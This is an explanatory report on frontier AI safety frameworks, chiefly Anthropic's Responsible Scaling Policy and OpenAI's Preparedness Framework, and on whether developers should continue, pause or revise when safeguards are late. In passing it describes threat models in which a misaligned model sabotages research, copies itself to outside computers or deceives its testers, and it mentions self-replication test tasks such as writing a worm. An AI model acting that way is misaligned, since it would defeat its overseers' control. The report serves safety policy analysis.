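# When an AI developer cannot meet its own safety commitments: continue, pause or revise

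## How a safety framework is meant to work, and the choice when safeguards are late

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and which protections it will apply once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

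A safety framework works as intended only if the protections are ready by the time a model needs them. If they are not, the developer can continue with stopgaps, hold the model back, stop training or change its own rules. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, while OpenAI halted part of its training later that year.

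### The working parts

A developer starts by identifying a threat, which is a plausible way an AI model could lead to mass harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the usual ones: a model helps someone make a biological weapon, automates or strengthens cyberattacks, or does expert-level AI research that speeds up the development of more capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

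For each threat, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its current protections are no longer enough. The lowest weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI has two levels for each threat, High for models that make an existing danger significantly worse and Critical for models that create a danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

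Developers then have to test whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and can add slower studies with human experts. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. It treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later get out of the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it.

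When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must have certain safeguards in place. Some prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring its users. Others prevent theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL). The safeguards in ASL-3, the first demanding tier it applied, had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and attempts at theft by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic expected protection against theft alone to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. OpenAI adds safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that nobody gave it.

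The last part is a decision, which the developer faces at three stages: training, internal use and release. Early frameworks concentrated on release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, objected to this in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and a misaligned model used inside the company could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this objection. A model rated High needs security controls during development and misuse safeguards before release, while one rated Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

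At both companies, management makes the final decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the process. The people who decide whether the safeguards are adequate are therefore also responsible for the company's products and revenue.

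### Why safeguards come late

Developers train models to be more capable in general, then find out which dangerous things a model has learned to do. Dangerous abilities can increase sharply from one model to the next. When OpenAI wrote its framework in April 2025, it had no Critical model and expected to update the document before it had one. It had not yet worked out what Critical safeguards would consist of, so the framework's instruction for every Critical threshold was to "halt further development" until it had. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an upcoming model. All its earlier models had been at High or below. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the announcement.

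The Astra announcement also illustrates a problem with tests. A cautious developer that "cannot rule out" that its model has crossed a threshold has to act weeks or months before it knows whether the model has. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic had foreseen a "substantial period" in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. Better tests would shorten that period, but it may be getting longer. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described evaluators short of time and computing power while models' abilities became harder to measure.

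Security is slow for a different reason. RAND (2024), a research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on protecting model weights and defined five security levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops crime syndicates and disgruntled insiders, and level 5 stops a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most developers between levels 2 and 3 and estimated that level 5 could take five years of research and development. *Security*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, gave a similar estimate of companies' current levels but warned that no company states its level publicly. These estimates are rough, but new models appear several times a year, so security would lag behind model releases even if the five-year figure were far off.

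Nobody yet knows how to build some safeguards. SecurityWeek quoted RAND's 2024 judgement that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible". Another example is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says it wants structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to build towards.

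### Three failures that look alike

Whether it helps to wait for a late safeguard depends on why it is late. Outsiders can't see the reason, only that the model has crossed the framework's threshold without the promised protection.

Sometimes the developer knows what safeguard to build but needs more time or more engineers to finish it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was in this position in August 2026, when many of its research workloads sat idle until staff could move them into better-isolated environments. A delay clearly makes sense in this case because it has an end date.

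A company may also be unable to put a safeguard in place on its own. Level 5 security probably needs a government's help, and no developer can keep the world's total risk from AI low if its rivals release equally dangerous models without protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the policy research group GovAI, Anthropic changed its policy mainly because a company that stops alone falls behind and less careful developers take the lead. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but point out that a pause could have been a credible signal of danger and prompted others to act. That is the best argument for stopping in such a case, because waiting will not by itself produce the safeguard.

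The threshold may also be in the wrong place, so that the model crosses it without becoming as dangerous as the developer had assumed. The reverse error, a model that is dangerous below the threshold, is worse and harder to notice. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The 2026 version replaced it with a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The newer wording is arguably closer to the actual worry, which is speed. But developers tend to discover that a threshold is badly drawn when they are about to cross it, and Williams and Freund note a related temptation never to declare that a threshold has been reached when doing so would be burdensome. One check is to ask whether the developer would have moved the threshold if the safeguards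 had been ready.

### The options and their costs

A developer whose safeguards are late can continue with interim measures, which are temporary protections used until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed them only if they gave the same level of assurance as the standard they replaced. Its examples were blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model in one subject, and storing the model's weights in an isolated network. Users get a worse product, and the developer has to do extra monitoring, which OpenAI said uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If management is wrong that the interim measures give the same level of assurance, the public bears a risk it had no say in.

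Restricting use or release means keeping the model from the public, or limiting it to vetted customers or a few employees. The developer loses revenue and legitimate users lose access, including, in cybersecurity, defenders who could have used the model to repair their systems. Delaying release removes the risk from customers' use of the model, but the risks from theft and internal use remain.

A training pause is more damaging to the developer. It leaves hardware idle, sets the company back against competitors and, in Anthropic's view, reduces its ability to do safety research, but it stops the model from becoming more capable. Anthropic's 2025 policy made the pause depend only on security, so training could continue without the misuse safeguards as long as the weights were safe from theft. This is reasonable for a model that has no outside users yet. The policy also allowed for deleting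 the weights if no milder measure could protect them.

The developer can also change its rules. It may revise the safeguard, accepting a different protection for the same threshold, which is harmless if the substitute stops the same attackers. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. A developer may instead revise the threshold, which costs little money but loses a good deal of trust. Or it may withdraw the commitment and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer open withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep, partly because an escape clause gives the company a reason to argue that the added risk is small even when it is not. But after a withdrawal,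 other companies may weaken their own promises, and the public loses a protection it may have been counting on.

### A worked timeline

In this invented example, a developer is training a model that it expects to cross its biological-weapons threshold in month 4. Training will end in month 5, and the developer plans to release the model in month 6. The threshold requires filters against misuse and stronger protection for the weights, but neither will be ready until month 7, three months after the model is expected to cross it.

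Theft matters throughout the gap, whether or not the company ever releases the model, because a thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments). The developer's filters and user monitoring run on its own servers, so they do not come with the copy, and further training can stop the model from refusing requests. The developer also cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

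| Option | Months 4 to 7 | Release | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with interim measures | Training finishes; the weights sit in an isolated network; the released model blocks most biology questions | Month 6, on time | The public, so far as the stopgaps are weaker than the real safeguards |
| Restrict release | Training finishes; a few employees use the model | Month 7, one month late | The public, through theft or insider misuse, for three months |
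| Pause training just before month 4 | No model over the threshold exists | Month 9, three months late | Nobody, from this model; rivals' models are unaffected |
| Revise the safeguard | A standard that the developer can meet by month 4 replaces the one due in month 7 | Month 6, on time | The public, if some attackers could beat the new standard but not the old |
| Revise the threshold | The new line lies above this model, so no new safeguards are due | Month 6, on time | The public, if the old line was right |
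| Withdraw the commitment | Training and release go ahead; the developer publishes its view of the risk | Month 6, on time | The public, to theft from month 4 and to misuse from month 6 |

The pause in the table works because it begins before the threshold. If the developer ran its tests only in month 5, when training is complete, dangerous weights would already be on its servers, and stopping further training would do nothing about them. METR notes in a footnote that taking a model offline ends the risk from its users, but the weights remain a risk for as long as they exist and security is weak. To get the full benefit of a pause, a developer therefore needs forecasts, as well as tests during training. It could also slow the run from the start so that the model reaches the threshold in month 7, an approach known as pacing. The release would still come about three months late, but the developer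 would avoid a sudden stop.

Both dates are also forecasts. If the model crosses the threshold a month early and the safeguards slip by two months, the gap doubles from three months to six. Restricting release would then set the developer back three months instead of one, a pause would set it back six, and stopgaps designed for three months would have to hold for twice as long.

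## 2023: The first promises to pause and the dispute over them

Anthropic made the first detailed promise to pause on 19 September 2023, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A week later METR (then called ARC Evals), which had advised Anthropic on the policy, published the general idea behind it and urged other developers to adopt their own policies.

### What ARC Evals proposed

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop releasing or improving models until those protections improved. The policy has to cover the test results that would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, the protections each danger requires, the testing schedule, the response if protections fall short, and a way for outsiders to check that the developer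 is following the policy.

The right response depends on which protection is missing. If a developer can't reliably stop users from getting a model's help to make a biological weapon, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't protect that model's weights from theft, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security is good enough. For a model that could copy itself from computer to computer and acquire resources, ARC Evals suggested confining it to extremely secure settings, pausing further development, or both. Some imaginable models, such as one that could cause human extinction, would need protections that depend on scientific advances whose timing nobody can predict, and for these a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

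ARC Evals worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones pressed ahead, so it suggested an exception. A developer could continue if it believed that other companies' scaling posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. This is a demanding condition, since few companies would want to admit that their product poses an immediate risk of catastrophe, but each company would decide for itself whether the exception applied.

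ARC Evals also did not expect that voluntary promises would contain the risk. It edited the proposal in October to make this clearer, after readers worried that ARC Evals seemed to be offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

### Anthropic's version 1.0

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered models that posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, including Claude 2, which could give some information about biological weapons but not reliably enough to be useful in practice. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any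 ASL-3 model.

Anthropic gave five sample tasks for self-replication, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that would spread to undefended machines on a test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

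To get warning before a model became dangerous, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that the model's training would have taken without improvements in technique. It would also test every three months, in case better fine-tuning or tools had made an existing model more capable. It aimed to design the tests so that models would trigger them at a sixth of the effective compute at which they would become dangerous.

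The margin has to be larger than the testing interval. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold margin, the tests should detect warning signs from 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and does not test it again until effective compute has grown fourfold, to 396. The model is then still a third below the danger point. If the true margin were only threefold, the warning signs would start at 200 units. A test at 199 would find nothing, and the next, at 796, would come after the model had passed 600. The scheme therefore relied on Anthropic knowing how far its tests were from the danger, which was hard to estimate for abilities no model had yet shown. Anthropic later admitted that it had fallen short of some of its testing rules.

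If a model triggered the tests and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not, it would pause training and study the model. What happened next depended on what it found:

- If the tests had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and resume.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stop until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
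- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

The general promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The "and/or" reflects two kinds of safeguard. Anthropic had to have security measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and measures against misuse before anyone used one, inside or outside the company. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to let customers keep using the models they already had during one. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

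Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic expected most changes to be small, but it could also imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

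This exception was narrower than the one ARC Evals had suggested. The 2023 text allowed for rivals who ignored similar limits, but only in an emergency of roughly that size. A footnote also barred Anthropic from treating its own models as less dangerous on the grounds that other companies had dangerous models. A company that was merely losing customers to a less careful competitor could not use the exception and could only change the policy.

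### OpenAI's draft

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, both with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating was High or below. OpenAI could therefore continue training a model rated Critical in cybersecurity without safeguards and High with them, but could not release it.

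Anthropic ignored safety training when it assigned a model to a level, because a thief could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1% of the original training cost. OpenAI counted the training in its rating with safeguards. That makes sense for a product that runs on the company's own servers, where the safeguards stay in place, but less sense for deciding whether to keep developing a model that someone might steal. A separate OpenAI rule required stronger security against theft by the time a model was rated High without safeguards. But OpenAI let its own security team decide what was strong enough, whereas Anthropic had at least stated a goal that criminals and terrorists should be unlikely to steal a model and that states should be able to do so only at significant expense.

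OpenAI's draft was stricter about timing. It called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, and a forecast alone could stop a training run. In one worked example, staff find a better way to prompt a model and expect the next model to reach a Critical rating in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the new model until safeguards can bring the rating back to High. OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026, though by then it had replaced the draft.

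OpenAI's draft had no competitor clause; the company added one in 2025. The draft described pausing as a "last resort (but potentially necessary)". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was to look for the least disruptive measures that would not compromise safety. The chief executive would make the final decision, and the board could reverse it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the draft but thought that its Critical thresholds were too high and that it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the metrics. The cybersecurity threshold supports his first criticism, because a model could do enormous damage without meeting it. To meet it, a model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

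### The case for deciding early

Evan Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that developers and governments are much more willing to sacrifice potential future value than value they already hold. A company that promises in advance to stop is sacrificing future value. By the time a dangerous model exists, the company has paid for the training, customers are waiting and competitors may be weeks behind, but if it has already promised to stop, someone at least has to argue for breaking the promise.

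The promise is less impressive because the models of 2023 did not trigger it, so neither company had yet shown that it would accept the losses from a pause. Anthropic's commitment to plan its finances for a pause was probably the most useful part, if the company followed through, because a business that can survive a pause has less reason to avoid one.

Outsiders can also hold a developer to a written rule. This was one of Paul Christiano's main arguments in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). Christiano, who had developed the idea of RSPs with ARC Evals, thought a vague promise to improve safety at some point was not enough. If developers stated their conditions for pausing, the public and policymakers could debate whether those conditions were adequate and press for better ones.

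Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company had followed its own rules. Christiano conceded that nobody had yet worked out the audits that would give outsiders confidence in Anthropic's security. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and wanted other companies to copy Anthropic's commitment to pause. But they found that the policy's outside verification came too late, and recommended that external auditors check the results of individual tests, as well as the methods, starting at ASL-3 instead of ASL-4.

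Advance promises might also lead companies to build safeguards sooner. When Anthropic announced its policy, it said that solving the safety problems would "unlock further scaling". It hoped that if all the leading developers adopted such rules, they would compete to solve safety problems first. This reasoning seems right for safeguards that a company knows how to build, such as better security against criminals. The incentive is weaker where nobody knows how to build the safeguard, because the company can instead resume scaling by lowering the standard or rewriting the test.

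Another argument was political: people who thought AI catastrophically dangerous and people who thought the danger far-fetched could both accept a rule that applied only if tests found a danger. Christiano estimated that a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, which would still leave a lot of risk. He agreed it was reasonable to object to the word "responsible" if private companies were causing a 1% risk of extinction.

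### A compromise, or a substitute for a real pause?

Many of those who argued over RSPs in late 2023 agreed that the risks were severe but disagreed about whether a conditional promise to pause would make a stronger pause more likely or take its place.

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky supported RSPs, although they were not his first choice. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the present course. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on more capable general models, the hardware for training them and important improvements in algorithms. The pause might last for decades, with occasional small steps forward.

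Karnofsky worried that campaigners would ask for this and get something worse. Researchers might move to countries without a pause. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to stockpile chips and improve their algorithms, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Weak enforcement might stop only the most cautious people. He still thought that a US law against training runs larger than those at the time would probably be good, even without international enforcement, if it had broad public support and lasted until there was a convincing way to limit the risks. He thought a patchily enforced executive order that the next president would likely overturn would be bad. He had little confidence in either judgement.

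One reader replied that Karnofsky had underestimated the public, since surveys suggested considerable support for a strongly enforced global pause. Others objected to the word "compromise", arguing that RSPs were a compromise with people who worried less than Karnofsky did and offered little to people who worried more. Another asked how far his interests had affected his conclusion. Karnofsky had disclosed at the top of the post that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't determine whether his concern about partial pauses is valid. Christiano had a similar concern about a pause in the West that did not restrict hardware production.

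Karnofsky also answered the fear that governments would adopt RSPs and stop there. He expected governments to treat the industry's promises as a minimum if there was strong political support for tougher rules, and he thought a conditional pause was better than nothing if there wasn't. His answer leaves out the case in between, where support is moderate and a company's promise to regulate itself is enough to persuade undecided politicians to wait.

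Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, was more enthusiastic. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask developers and governments to write that condition into an RSP. He thought "pause" on its own was too vague for a government to act on. He hoped that companies would adopt RSPs voluntarily, that governments would then make them compulsory, and that researchers would meanwhile learn to understand models well enough to show they were safe. If the research was late, the rules would block further scaling and companies would have to move resources into the research.

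Some critics doubted that version 1.0 would ever block anything, because its security requirements were things Anthropic already planned to do. Hubinger answered that if the model was ready before the security measures were, Anthropic had to wait. He was right about the text, but a promise to finish feasible work before training a model is much weaker than a promise to wait for a safeguard that nobody has invented. Anthropic had not yet worked out the levels at which it might have to wait for such a safeguard.

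A reviewer returned to Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 and found the plan less plausible, because Anthropic had still not set out its ASL-4 requirements and durable regulation looked unlikely soon. The reviewer thought that RSPs might be "pauses done right" if international regulation backed them, but not as voluntary promises. The reply was that government action had been the plan's second step from the beginning. That is true, so the plan depended on government action that no developer could promise.

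### Tests that a developer can pass or rewrite

Other commenters expected the tests themselves to fail because developers would choose some measures of safety, adjust their models until they scored well, and then scale up models that were no safer than before. A score tends to become a worse guide to what it was meant to measure once people have a strong reason to improve it.

One defender replied that models at the time were unlikely to deceive their testers about what they could do, but conceded that testers would probably draw out less of a model's ability than the public would. Anthropic said it would use nearly its best techniques to draw out a model's abilities, and would take care that the model's refusals did not hide them. Hubinger thought researchers could reliably test what a model can do, given fine-tuning and careful engineering. He agreed that nobody yet knew how to reliably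 test what a model would try to do, and wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap for such tests until somebody did.

This answers only part of the objection. A test can still miss a danger that its designers did not think of, even if the model is hiding nothing. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model could do. Passing a test is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than failing one is of danger.

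Version 1.0 also let Anthropic replace a test that it judged too cautious. A rule like this is necessary because early tests will sometimes be wrong, and a company should not have to stop for long over a false alarm. But Anthropic would be judging the test after it had halted an expensive training run. The board had to approve the change before training resumed, which was a real check but not independent of the company.

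### A risk policy without risk numbers

Simeon Campos argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that AI developers had ignored the risk management methods of other dangerous industries. Those industries usually decide how much risk is acceptable, list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each event is, and reduce the risks until they fall below the limit. RSPs started with a few dangerous abilities and never stated an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic, for example, called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could persist on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that if a model did persist, nobody could tell whether the company had been careless or unlucky.

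He drew a comparison with nuclear power, where US regulators require reactor designs to show a theoretical core damage rate of at most once in 10,000 years. Anderson-Samways and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's levels. They cited a survey of several countries and industries by Flamberg and colleagues (2016), in which the highest tolerable frequency of accidents killing at least 1,000 people ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. They read Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse as the point at which AI added as much risk in some area as all other sources combined. For biological catastrophes, research suggested that those other sources caused about one event in 100 years. A model could therefore pose a hundred times the risk allowed by the most lenient limit before it reached ASL-4.

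One objection is that engineers understand reactors but nobody understands large AI models, so any such number would be a guess. Campos answered that nuclear engineers started estimating risks in the 1970s, when they too had few accidents to learn from, and became more careful by doing it. This is a good reason to publish estimates but a weaker one for making a pause depend on them, because a company could pick the experts whose guesses fell below the limit. Campos wanted an independent body to choose the forecasters, which would make that harder.

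Campos was harshest about ARC Evals' exception for developers with reckless rivals, which he called the "white knight clause". He argued that every company could use it, since no company thinks it is the bad one. He also doubted that having to inform the state would deter anyone, since the clause matters only when the state is already failing to act. His first objection is strong against ARC Evals' wording, which depended on what a company believed about its rivals. It is weaker against Anthropic's, as he partly acknowledged, because other people could also see whether there was an emergency on that scale.

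One critic replied that Campos had spent most of his effort arguing something nobody disputed, that RSPs were insufficient. To the critic, the real question was whether weak rules now would make strong ones easier or harder to pass later. The critic expected many chances to improve the law as AI grew in economic importance. Campos expected dangerous models to arrive before governments had time to revise anything. He also thought politicians would struggle to tell a strong RSP from a weak one and would accept whichever version the companies offered.

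### Pausing together

Campos suggested that developers make a second promise, to follow stricter rules if every other large developer did too, enforcement was reliable, and the government gave them permission to depart from antitrust law. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the research group GovAI, had recently worked out a similar scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023).

It has five steps. Developers have their most advanced models tested for dangerous capabilities. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the dangerous capability and pause their own related work. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

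The main advantage is that a developer loses much less by being honest about a dangerous capability if its rivals have to pause too. A developer that pauses alone gives up its lead, so it has a reason not to look too hard for such capabilities. But rivals that would have to halt their own work because of somebody else's model have a reason to dispute the result.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure keeps developers to it. In the second, developers agree with one another in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests, which would make it harder for one company to conceal a result or apply an easier standard. In the strongest, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

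Alaga and Schuett considered the scheme promising but singled out antitrust law as an obstacle. Competition authorities try to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint decision to stop developing better models can closely resemble such an agreement, whatever the motive. The two versions that rely on an agreement between competitors seem the most exposed to antitrust action. Voluntary pausing is safer if each company decides independently, although companies that share test results and then stop at the same time might still attract suspicion. A legal requirement largely avoids the problem because the companies are obeying the law, not an agreement with each other. But a legislature must first pass it, and it binds only developers within that legislature's jurisdiction.

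## 2024 and 2025: Rules for late safeguards, reported shortfalls and early revisions

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Alaga and Schuett had proposed that companies pause together, but under these commitments each company would judge its own models, and none had to stop because a competitor had found something dangerous.

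### The Seoul commitments

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the agreed text reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, called on each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate protections. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue to develop and deploy it only if the company judged that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", if no protections could achieve that, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

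The pledge covered development as well as release. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge as a commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe, and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

Companies kept a lot of discretion. They chose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and assessed the remaining risk themselves. A threshold could rest on a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, so two companies could measure different things. The text also set out what a company should do if safeguards could not work, but not if they were only late, for example by three months.

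The signatories also kept the right to change their approaches as the science developed, provided they published their reasons. This applied to all the commitments on managing risk, including the one to stop. A company that weakened its stopping rule and explained why could therefore argue that it was still keeping its commitments. If METR's December 2025 count of twelve published frameworks is complete, at least four of the sixteen signatories had still not published one about ten months after the deadline.

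### What Anthropic would do if ASL-3 was not ready

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 15 October 2024, had a procedure for late safeguards, which versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept. Version 2.0 also changed the ASLs, which had described both models and safeguards in 2023, so that they described only safeguards. A separate list of capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed.

The procedure began when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that Anthropic could not show a model was far enough below a threshold. The model then needed ASL-3 safeguards. If these were ready, staff wrote a report arguing that they met the standard. The same two people approved it, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the decision before the company went ahead. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable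 levels".

Anthropic would first turn to interim measures, which had to give the same assurance as ASL-3 but be faster or simpler to put in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve these measures. They had to share their plan with the board and the Trust but did not need either body's consent. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed the product least for customers.

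Such measures were presumably temporary because they also hinder legitimate use. Blocking nearly all questions about viruses would turn away students and doctors, and a model whose weights are kept in an isolated network is hard for researchers to work on or to offer to millions of customers.

If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic promised stronger restrictions. It would replace a released model with one below the threshold until the ASL-3 deployment standard was in place. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. This commitment was firmer than version 1.0, which had left deletion for senior executives to decide. But Anthropic expected that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary", and the two people who could approve interim measures were also the ones who would have to conclude that those measures had failed. They would have a strong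 reason to accept an isolated network as good enough rather than destroy a model that had cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train.

A more mechanical rule applied to models still in training. If one model needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would not train another to the same level of effective compute until that security was in place. Suppose a finished model at 100 units needs ASL-3 security that is not yet in place, and a second model in training is at 60 units. Training can continue to 100, then has to stop until Anthropic has met the security standard and established that it is sufficient for the second model. Interim measures would let Anthropic keep the finished model, but if the rule is read literally, they would not end the pause in training.

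The rule depended on tracking effective compute during training, which Anthropic described as an open research question. If tests put a model just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also act earlier by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until ASL-3 was ready. This was an early, optional form of pacing. Anthropic also promised to rehearse a training pause and to warn people inside the company that one might happen.

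The procedure made a pause less likely than under version 1.0. In 2023, if a model triggered the tests before the security was ready, Anthropic would have paused training to investigate. From October 2024, management could respond with interim measures first. That is sensible if the measures are equivalent, since the public needs protection more than a pause, but nobody outside Anthropic had to agree that they were.

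### Four shortfalls in the first year

With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. It reported four shortfalls and judged that all of them posed minimal risk:

- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required.
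- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step.
- In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to provide the promised sixfold margin, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

The three-day delay is probably the least important shortfall. The weak testing techniques are more worrying because they make a model look safer than it is. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time will usually fail on a single try, but it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. An attacker can try as often as they like.

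Anthropic responded to the weak techniques by tracking such gaps and correcting its testing rules. Version 2.0 required testers to use a model without its safety training and to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. It also dropped an earlier rule about using 1% of computing power for this work. The new standard is more relevant to what an attacker could do, but harder for outsiders to check.

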